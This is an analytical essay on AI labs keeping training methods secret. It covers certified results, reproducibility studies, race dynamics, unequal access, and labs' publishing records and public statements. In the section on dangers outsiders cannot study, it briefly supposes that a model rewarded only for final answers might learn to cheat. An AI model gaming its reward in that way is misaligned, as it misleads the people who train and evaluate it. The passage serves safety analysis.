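OpenAI could keep its prompts secret without weakening the evidence for a proof that Lean had checked, because the proof contains that evidence. The evidence for the one-third training method, however, is a set of training runs, and checking every line of the code would not show whether the saving was real. Outsiders must therefore rely on reviewers who have repeated some of the runs.

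AGMAI's objection to selective access is also weaker for capability research. Letting every physicist read the Yang–Mills proof threatened nobody, and the reasons OpenAI and the committee gave for waiting concerned correctness. A laboratory that withholds a training method to slow its rivals is excluding some expert readers on purpose. Borrowed prestige and biased selection would still be problems, and they would last longer, because a method might stay secret for a year instead of a month.

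A journal could avoid some of the trouble over Yang–Mills by requiring the laboratory to announce nothing until the review ended, then printing the exact claim the reviewers had checked. If the laboratory then announced that it had cut the cost of training AI by two thirds, readers could see that it was claiming more than the reviewers had certified.

The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found could easily recur. A laboratory might deposit a written description of its method and give the reviewers working code that does something slightly different. The certificate would then be accurate about the code, but the description that readers eventually received might not work. Reviewers should therefore run the code and check that it matches the description.

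Mossel's standard requires publication, so it would rule out a certified bare result. Reviewers with private access could still answer some of the questions the standard is meant to answer. For example, they could search the training data for the test questions and report whether they appeared there. Readers would then learn whether the score was misleading, without receiving the data.

The Navier–Stokes case also suggests that a rival may need little news of a result to pursue it. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and it announced its own proof a week later. It says progress on an easier problem persuaded it to spend so much. People still dispute what else OpenAI knew, so nobody can tell how much time the rumours saved.

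## What is lost when methods stay secret

When a laboratory hides the one-third method from its rivals, it also prevents everyone else outside from correcting it, studying its risks or using it on a small budget. Supporters of secrecy can often reply that a few trusted people could do this work in private, but this reply is more convincing for some of these losses than for others.

### Mistakes that fewer people can find

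When a laboratory publishes its method, many casual users can catch a flaw that a small panel of reviewers missed. If three reviewers read the method closely and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 66 percent. If fifty other people try the published method, each with only a 5 percent chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. These figures are invented and assume that readers work independently.

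Recent measurements suggest that checking published results would find many problems. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. All the papers came with code, and the organisers had chosen them as spotlights, so they were probably better than average. Five people, working separately with help from coding agents, tried to reproduce each result. They got numbers compatible with the paper's for 70.3 percent of the results. For another 12.5 percent, the code ran but gave different numbers, and for 12.7 percent it would not run because of missing files, software conflicts or bugs. The rest needed too much computing power or restricted material.

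*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a larger and rougher exercise, in which 1,221 people used coding agents over 19 days to test the claims of 2,226 papers from the same conference. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The 23 percent is not an error rate, because the people checking also made mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one accusation after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

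Reproduction is much harder without code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* estimates that 64 percent of recent work is reproducible, based on a small earlier test in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data but only five of 15 that shared data alone. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 to reproduce. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41 percent of those with code, data and trained weights, 27 percent of those without weights, and 15 percent of those without code. The groups contained different papers, and many failures came from the agents' errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing code. A certified result published without its methods would give researchers even less to work from, since the papers without code still described their methods.

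Private checking can make up for some of this loss. Dong and Zheng's team tried it on 36 papers at the STAI-X conference, where authors put their code in private repositories and an AI agent checked it before publication. Human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten of the papers, including missing code and code that did not match the text. The authors fixed or explained the problems, and the reviewers closed every complaint, though some results had still not been fully reproduced. An unresolved complaint would have kept a paper out of the proceedings.

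Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose a less demanding check for authors who cannot release their code. Reviewers would compare the paper with the records of its training runs, then recalculate the scores from the model's saved answers. In a trial with five reviewers, this recalculation took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a longer one. The check would not catch forged answers. Hicsonmez and colleagues also argue that if a paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the method, a company gains only a little time by hiding its code, and that a paper without that information has little scientific value.

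A laboratory also has its own reason to find mistakes in its methods, because training models with a faulty one would waste money. It has less reason to correct an exaggerated announcement. As with the supposed new botulinum toxin, a mistake that gets past the first reviewers can last until somebody else obtains the material. Checking published work is getting easier, so a laboratory that keeps its method secret gives up more and more of these checks. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report that a coding agent can replicate a paper's numerical claims from the paper's materials alone.

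### Evidence for governments

Officials also depend on others to check research. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) gives the example of a 2010 economics paper which reported that a country's growth falls sharply once its debt passes a certain level. Governments used the paper to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. Researchers who later tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, and after correcting the analysis they found no consistent relation between debt and growth.

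Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams fear that if officials cannot tell which AI findings to trust, only companies will have good information, and regulators may end up serving the firms they are supposed to control. They want researchers to register experiments in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results. Their evidence comes from economics, medicine and psychology, and they give no example of an AI policy that went wrong this way.

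The one-third method could easily cause such a problem. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the saving holds at that scale, a company could build an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall outside the law. An official deciding whether to lower the limit would learn much more from a certificate than from the company's word. But the certificate imagined earlier covered only smaller models, and because the method is secret, the official could not ask an independent expert whether the saving was likely to hold for larger ones.

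### Dangers that outsiders cannot study

A training method can affect how a model misbehaves as well as how much it costs to train. For example, if the one-third method saved computing power by rewarding the model only for its final answers, the model might learn to cheat to get them. Researchers who knew this could train a small model the same way and look for cheating, but those who could only question the finished model might never find it.

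The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that outside evaluators with limited access are more likely to miss dangers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct independent safety research. Neither paper estimates how many dangers evaluators miss.

A company could describe its training to selected evaluators without publishing the details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of detail for training data. At the lowest level, the company lists the topics and sources it left out. At the next, it estimates how much potentially dangerous material got past its filters. At the highest, it gives a numerical breakdown of the data and lets evaluators search it under controls. Companies could redact sensitive information that the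 evaluation does not need.

This would protect the method while letting some safety research continue. But nobody else could investigate a concern the evaluators had not thought of, or develop a remedy for it.

### Attackers, defenders and competitors

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose weighing some of these losses by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them.

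How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends on their skills and on how much the publication leaves out. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

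The same two considerations apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how expensive it would be to spread. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically, so publishing the flaw after a warning usually helps defence. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because the blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear weapons.

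Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits social habits. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

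They count only security effects, leaving out the wider benefits of open science. They also leave out the dangers that arise when a technology spreads among people who mean no harm, which is the main worry in capability research. Their factors still help there, but the answers change:

| Factor | When the fear is misuse | When the fear is a faster race |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge anyway | Most criminals could not, some states could | Leading rivals often could, within months |
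| Being able to use it | Code and trained weights help most | The idea may be enough for a rival with engineers and chips |
| Finding a defence | Often possible for software flaws, seldom for weapons | Depends on whether the method helps researchers make models safer |
| Spreading the defence | A repair may reach everyone automatically | Each rival must choose to adopt the safety technique |

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend the framework to people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals ahead of safety. This describes a company that rushes out a model to keep up with a competitor better than "attacker" does. The remedy is then to fix the technology itself, and they suggest that researchers could delay publication until they have fixed it. For the one-third method, that would mean waiting until somebody knew how to make models trained with it safe, but secrecy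 would keep out most of the people who could do that work.

The framework's distinction between attackers and defenders fits capability research less well. A competitor that receives the method might also invent the next important safety technique, and the laboratory that withholds the method is competing too. Even a careful competitor adds to the pressure to race by moving faster.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race between teams that can each skip safety precautions to finish first. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them, or more information about each team's capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* gives a more mixed answer. When a small lead is unlikely to decide the race, public knowledge of capabilities reduces the danger on balance, because teams that find they are far apart have less reason to skip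 precautions. Both models concern knowledge of who is ahead. A certified result published without its method gives rivals this knowledge in a form they can trust, so withholding the method does not remove the hazard.

### Telling safety work from capability work

The loss to safety research would be smaller if laboratories withheld only capability methods. Many methods serve both purposes, however.

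A method that cuts the cost of training could begin as a safety project. Suppose that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, find that two thirds of the training examples hardly change it. They can now trace an unwanted behavior to the examples that caused it. A developer who reads their paper can also leave out the two thirds that hardly change the model and train for a third of the cost.

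Training methods for capability and safety also overlap. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 better at mathematics and, later, to make it less harmful. An improvement to the algorithm made for reducing harm would probably also help with mathematics.

Evaluations are often easier to share, but they can also help developers improve their AI. Salunkhe and colleagues built a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research, a skill that could help people check scientific claims. They note that some people also see it as a prerequisite for AI that improves itself. They found that the agents' most common mistake was writing out a whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. A developer could use that finding to train its agents to avoid the mistake.

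Several proposed rules would help, though none settles every case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes some research on testing for dangerous abilities as an "area of mutual interest", which suggests sharing work that benefits all competitors. That would cover a test for bioweapons knowledge but would not help with the interpretability example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends controlling dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields of science. This rule is sensible for misuse, but it is hard to apply to a more efficient training method, which has no single dangerous use.

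Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, because a single paper can look harmless on its own. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said that nobody could steer its text well enough for propaganda, but later research began to solve that problem. Reviewers who followed this advice would hold back more capability research but also more safety research, since almost any insight into how models work might eventually make them cheaper.

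For mixed cases, reviewers could instead estimate how much computing power the work would save a rival and how much withholding it would hurt safety researchers. They could also split the paper. In the interpretability example, the researchers could publish the method for tracing unwanted behavior and withhold the finding about which examples to drop, although a capable reader might soon rediscover it.

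A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when a company does the sorting alone. Anthropic had quietly limited what its model Claude Fable 5 would do for AI researchers. According to Fortune (2026), the critics included developers of open models and safety experts who usually agree with the company. Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and people at non-profits should have had unrestricted access. The article also includes a complaint from a researcher who works on language models for genomes and would no longer try to use Fable. The dispute was about access to a model, but a journal that sorted papers badly would anger the same two groups.

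### Who falls furthest behind

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a paper help different readers. Experts who almost made the discovery gain most from the idea, less skilled groups from the code, and groups that cannot afford to train a model from the weights. A laboratory that explained its idea but withheld the code and weights would therefore do little to slow a rich competitor, and would deprive universities and small firms of the parts they most need.

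Universities already depend heavily on what others release. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied acknowledgements of earlier code in conference papers. A fifth of the code collections received 81.5 percent of the acknowledgements, and many of the most popular came from large models whose developers had released the weights.

The leading laboratories, meanwhile, keep using their own secret methods and can still read everyone else's papers.

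Universities can benefit from new methods, although these would largely not help them compete at the frontier, where they lack the chips. Mertens and colleagues found that better techniques had made a much larger difference to small models than to the biggest ones, and universities can train small models. Cheaper training helps their work on safety and medicine even if they never catch up with OpenAI.

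Companies can also offer access to their finished models. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began giving selected scientists free subscriptions, worth $200 a month, to its best public model. It offered 10,000 places that summer and planned to reach 100,000 through 2027. Critics saw the offer as a way to make scientists dependent on one supplier. The model's weights stayed closed, so recipients could use it in their research but could not fully examine it.

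Access to the models is also uneven. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London, where leading mathematicians discussed their fear of depending on two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company had promised $5 million to a fund that would give some researchers access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply, and that the same was true of most countries. Martin Hairer said that open models were no substitute because they could not compete with the best ones.

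Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepted that some secrets are legitimate, such as a way to break the encryption that protects online commerce. But he called private ownership of fundamental knowledge deeply objectionable. He compared the companies with CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the equipment. A similar board could decide who sees a secret training method. This would be fairer than letting the company decide, but researchers would still have to apply for information that anyone could read in a published paper. Jim Portegies, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, made the same point that free papers let anyone on Earth build on new mathematics.

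### When other researchers stop sharing

Secrecy at a few companies could make other researchers more secretive too. In September 2026, after the announcement about Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers might then stop sharing promising directions, which Tao said "would reverse centuries of traditions of open science" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

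A young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced stronger numerical results, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published first. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao worries other young mathematicians may lose years of work.

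There is little evidence yet of how many researchers are sharing less. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* says that some mathematicians have begun to share fewer ideas, but gives no numbers. Better data exist for machine learning, where Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large conferences they studied. This does not contradict the long rise described in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, because that study ends in 2024. Nobody has shown that company secrecy caused the fall. Authors may have had less time to tidy their code, and they still have some reason to share it, since papers with code receive about twice as many citations as those without.

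Registering ideas in secret would only slightly ease Tao's problem. A cryptographic commitment to an unfinished approach would help a mathematician in an argument over credit. But a company could still finish the proof, and colleagues would still not hear about the idea in time to improve it.

### Six months, twelve months or for good

Many of these losses shrink if the journal opens its sealed copy on a fixed date, and the laboratory often gives up little in return. In the starting example, a rival needs six months to find the method if it knows only the result, and two if it has the full paper. If the journal publishes the paper in month 4, the rival has the method working in month 6, the same as without the paper, so secrecy after month 4 does not slow it. If the announcement gives so little direction that the rival needs ten months, secrecy is useful until month 8. A six-month delay therefore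 protects the laboratory's lead as well as permanent secrecy does in the first case, and a twelve-month delay does so in both.

Either delay restores most error correction, provided the sealed copy works when it is opened. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents the original code for results that people had already reproduced, and the agents succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. With repaired code, installation instructions, ready-made scripts and a written guide, they succeeded 92.6 percent of the time. The laboratory should prepare such a package before sealing it, because the people who remember the details may be gone a year later.

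Safety research recovers less when a sealed method is eventually published, because the model may already be in use. If the laboratory starts a three-month training run on the day it announces the method and releases the model straight afterwards, people will have used the model for three months when a six-month seal opens, and for nine months when a twelve-month seal opens. Evaluators would need to see the method before the model's release. Until the seal opens, officials would also have only the certificate to rely on.

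Misclassifying a paper does less harm when there is a fixed release date. If reviewers wrongly treat a safety paper as capability research, other safety researchers get it six or twelve months late instead of never.

For universities and small firms, the difference between delayed publication and permanent secrecy grows every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods double the efficiency of computing power every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an outsider would need roughly 1.3 to 2.3 times as much computing power to match laboratories that withheld all their progress in methods for six months, and 1.8 to 5.3 times as much if they withheld it for twelve. Those gaps would then stay constant. If the laboratories never published, the outsider would need roughly 6 to 150 times as much after three years. The real gap would be smaller, because outsiders make discoveries too and some methods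 would leak.

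## What AI labs publish and what they say about it

Many AI companies would have to become more open to comply with a rule that methods be published after six or twelve months. More than half of the most valuable start-ups have never led a research paper, and several leading laboratories keep the training methods of their best models secret. Company leaders often say they make publishing decisions for safety reasons, and outsiders can partly check this against what the companies do.

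### Counting company papers

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. Ioannidis is a Stanford professor who studies how reliable research is. The team examined all 317 AI unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025.

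The team counted a publication only if its first or last author worked at the company. The first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the project, so the rule leaves out papers to which a company merely contributed. Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, reports a total of 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed papers and 688 were preprints.

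According to Herald Business, 166 of the companies had no publications, while 16 companies produced 59.9 percent of the total. That is an average of about 78 publications for each of the 16, and about six for each of the other 135 that published anything. In 2025, the whole group led about 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, or roughly one in a thousand.

OpenAI received 39.4 percent of all the group's citations, and Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, received 26.6 percent. Citations build up over years, so much of OpenAI's share may come from papers it published when it was more open. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers that met the team's rule.

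Ioannidis had earlier criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, for making claims that no published research supported. The company turned out to be a fraud. In the new study, the correlation between an AI company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. If investors don't reward papers, a journal that gives credit for certified results published without their methods would benefit a company's researchers more than its owners.

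Several people in the industry told reporters that the low numbers reflect ordinary business incentives. Grasso explains that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but an AI company gains little by revealing a technical advance. The usual example is Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, a design the whole industry used for free even though Google patented part of it. Peer review can also take months, which is a long time for a start-up.

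The count also misses much of what companies release. Staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describe a "blogification" of research, in which companies announce models through blog posts and technical reports and put the code or data online. The count might exclude reports that appeared only on a company's website, though it could include those posted as preprints. Loisel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture research that stayed inside a company or whose authors did not disclose their employer. The sample also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft because it covers only private companies.

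The count can also overstate openness, because a paper that lists a model's scores but omits its training method counts as much as one that discloses everything. The study is good evidence that most AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but it doesn't measure how many methods they withhold.

### From the OpenAI charter to the DeepMind embargo

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it then published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. "Safety and security" could refer to misuse, to a faster race or to both. Conjecture's internal policy goes further and makes the pace of progress itself a reason for secrecy.

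The prediction about publishing less came true with GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 gave scores on many exams and tests but left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, so readers cannot tell whether it would have published the method if it had faced no competitors.

For about a decade, large technology companies had recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the race to make money from AI after ChatGPT had changed this, with leading companies asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers.

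In 2025, press reports described a six-month embargo on some papers at Google DeepMind and a stricter process for approving publication. An embargo withholds the result as well as the method until it ends. In the earlier example, a rival needs 12 months to find a method on its own, six months if it knows the result and two with the full paper. The rival would therefore have the method working in month 8 if the laboratory stayed silent for six months and then published everything, but in month 6 if the laboratory announced the result immediately and never published the method.

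A laboratory that can keep quiet would therefore slow this rival more by withholding the whole paper for six months than by publishing the results and keeping only the method secret permanently, and other scientists would eventually get the full paper. But staying quiet is difficult for a company, because putting the method into a product or boasting about the product's price gives rivals part of the result early.

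By the end of that year, the trend extended beyond papers. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported on a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

### Where the labs stood in 2026

OpenAI published a great deal in 2026, including its AI-written proofs and a measure of its progress in training, but little about how it trains its models. Anthropic published its lattice attack but did not release the model that found it. Both companies withheld the weaknesses they had found in encryption already in use, where the danger of misuse is much easier to see.

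Google's record varies by subject. It eventually released the code for AlphaFold 3, but it withheld its quantum circuits.

Chinese companies publish more consistently than American ones, according to Grasso. DeepSeek described the stages of R1's training, and Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. The weights are valuable to universities and small firms even without the training method.

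A developer that releases its model's weights can still disclose little about safety. In December 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of v3.2, which it said came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to know. Transformer thought the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but pointed out that a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them.

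DeepSeek shared methods and weights but reported no safety tests for v3.2, while OpenAI shared a measure of its progress but no method. A safety researcher would want test results from DeepSeek and the method from OpenAI. A single scale from open to closed therefore doesn't describe these companies well.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives scores for how well the company's models predicted text, going back to GPT-3.5. Laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets. The scores are for base models, which have finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. These models haven't yet had later training, such as the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

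A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The perplexity is e raised to the power L. For example, if a model gave three tokens in a row probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent, L is about 0.92 and the perplexity about 2.5. The model was as uncertain as if it had chosen each time among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

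OpenAI tested its models on part of its own codebase kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, where lower is better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37 percent, and the recent model 47 percent. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the recent model would give 100 tokens of the real code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

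Pachocki links these scores to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI began solving major open problems in mathematics once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and to cross it only after meeting a definite goal for understanding and monitoring their models. One possible goal is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

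OpenAI acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" and decided that shared safety measures mattered more. Competitors may also have learned from the figures which stage of training to work on. thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The progress before GPT-5.3 must have come mostly from the stages of training after pretraining. A rival that had concluded there was little left to gain from pretraining now has good reason to reconsider.

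Pachocki says much less about how to get such gains. In a footnote to the essay, he attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He doesn't say how much came from each or describe any of the research, so readers learn that something worked but get almost no direction for trying it themselves.

A limit on perplexity could cover gains from better methods, such as the one-third method, that a limit on computing power would not. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason, but was not sure it was the right measure.

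The score is hard to compare across companies because models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with shorter tokens will usually score lower on each one. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, but one's tokens average four characters and the other's average three. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.57, because the same total uncertainty is divided among a third more tokens. Dividing by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens removes this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a text to test on.

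Microsoft showed that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, promised to share future progress on a common set of text.

Other objections concern what the score means. Reasoning models became much more capable without any fall in perplexity, so the score misses at least that kind of progress. Some of the text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.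 OpenAI admits the amount of text was small.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have certified the figures. A trusted body could do so without seeing the algorithm or the training data, though it would need access to unreleased base models. It could choose recently written code that no model had seen, run each base model on it, and calculate perplexity from the probabilities the model assigned. Perplexity is therefore one of the easier AI results to certify without publishing a method.

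### Altman on science, Amodei on safety

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the *Cheeky Pint* podcast that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery," according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had more unpublished breakthroughs, he answered, "We do. Of course." Critics accused the company of acting as a gatekeeper.

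The two remarks are compatible if OpenAI is still checking the results or writing them up. OpenAI waited ten days after finishing the Lean translation of its Yang–Mills proof before announcing the proof. But Altman gave no deadline, so a discovery could stay unpublished for years without clearly breaking the principle. The principle also depends on whether "fundamental" covers only results like a theorem about fluids or also a promising drug molecule.

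The commercial value of such discoveries could affect that decision. Buntz, in *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer*, recalls that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, outlined ways the company could share in the value of scientific discoveries, including licensing and intellectual property agreements. Anthropic has begun its own drug-discovery programmes. A proof about prime gaps earns almost nothing in licence fees, so OpenAI's generosity with mathematics is little evidence of what it would do with a valuable molecule. It is even weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with training methods, which Altman's principle doesn't mention.

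In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt and shares detailed risk analyses with the public. Competition for staff is also meant to spread good practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

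Amodei also admits a tension in this plan. A company influences its rivals most when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic could follow the plan sincerely and still train stronger models as fast as it can, but a company interested only in profit would do the same. Publishing a safety technique is therefore better evidence of Amodei's stated aim than leading is, especially if Anthropic could have made money by keeping the technique secret.

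In these statements, Altman argues for releasing science and Amodei for releasing safety work. Neither promises to withhold a capability method to slow other companies. People who want to keep capability methods secret can agree with both men, but neither has committed his company to letting outside reviewers examine such methods or to a date for releasing them.

### How well statements have predicted conduct

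OpenAI correctly predicted in its charter that it would publish less, but this is weak evidence of its motive, because either safety concerns or a profitable product would have made a company more secretive between 2018 and 2023. Its prediction that it would share more work on safety and standards is a better test. The perplexity essay fits that prediction well, but OpenAI's handling of some safety incidents fits it badly.

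The charter may also be a poor guide to current policy, because a company can rewrite such a document whenever it likes. OpenAI issued new principles in 2026 that mention artificial general intelligence twice, compared with 12 times in the 2018 charter, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message that OpenAI was signalling that none of its statements on AI safety was "carved in stone". His criticism is harsh, since a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But the condition gives outsiders reason to expect OpenAI's restraint to last only as long as its rivals'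 does.

Critics say Anthropic has also departed from earlier assurances. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and that it was not confident this would go well. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Impressions from private conversations are hard to verify, so written commitments deserve more weight.

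Even written statements can be less binding than they sound. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers often add such sentences to protect a company from lawsuits, but an investor who believed this one would not have expected Anthropic to slow down.

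On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said that the company wanted the model to meet a higher standard and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

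This promise is better than a general call for caution because it names an action and a date. Somebody inside the company can check in January whether the run started early. Pachocki's proposal is less definite. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone companies must reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI could therefore claim to be following it while training almost any model.

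### Telling safety from profit

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives directly, but they can look for behaviour that would be more likely under one motive than another. Suppose an observer thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be mainly concerned about safety or mainly about profit. If 90 percent of each kind would hide a valuable training method, the observer learns nothing about a laboratory's main motive when it hides one. But if 40 percent of the safety-minded laboratories would delay their own next model, and only 10 percent of the profit-minded ones would, a delay raises the probability that safety is the main motive from 50 to 80 percent. These percentages are invented, and a real laboratory can have both motives at once.

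The signs differ according to whether the laboratory fears misuse, wants to slow its rivals or wants to make money:

| Sign | Fear of misuse | Slowing rivals | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | Shows the method to vetted experts, possibly including a rival's | Shows it to experts who can keep it from rivals | Prefers checks that help sales, and control over the report |
| Release date | When defences are ready | When rivals have found the method | When the method no longer earns money |
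| Unflattering results | Warns people who need to defend themselves | Publishes them unless they reveal the method | Publishes successes sooner than failures |
| Cost to the speaker | Turns away risky customers | Slows its own next model too | Accepts few costs that competitors escape |

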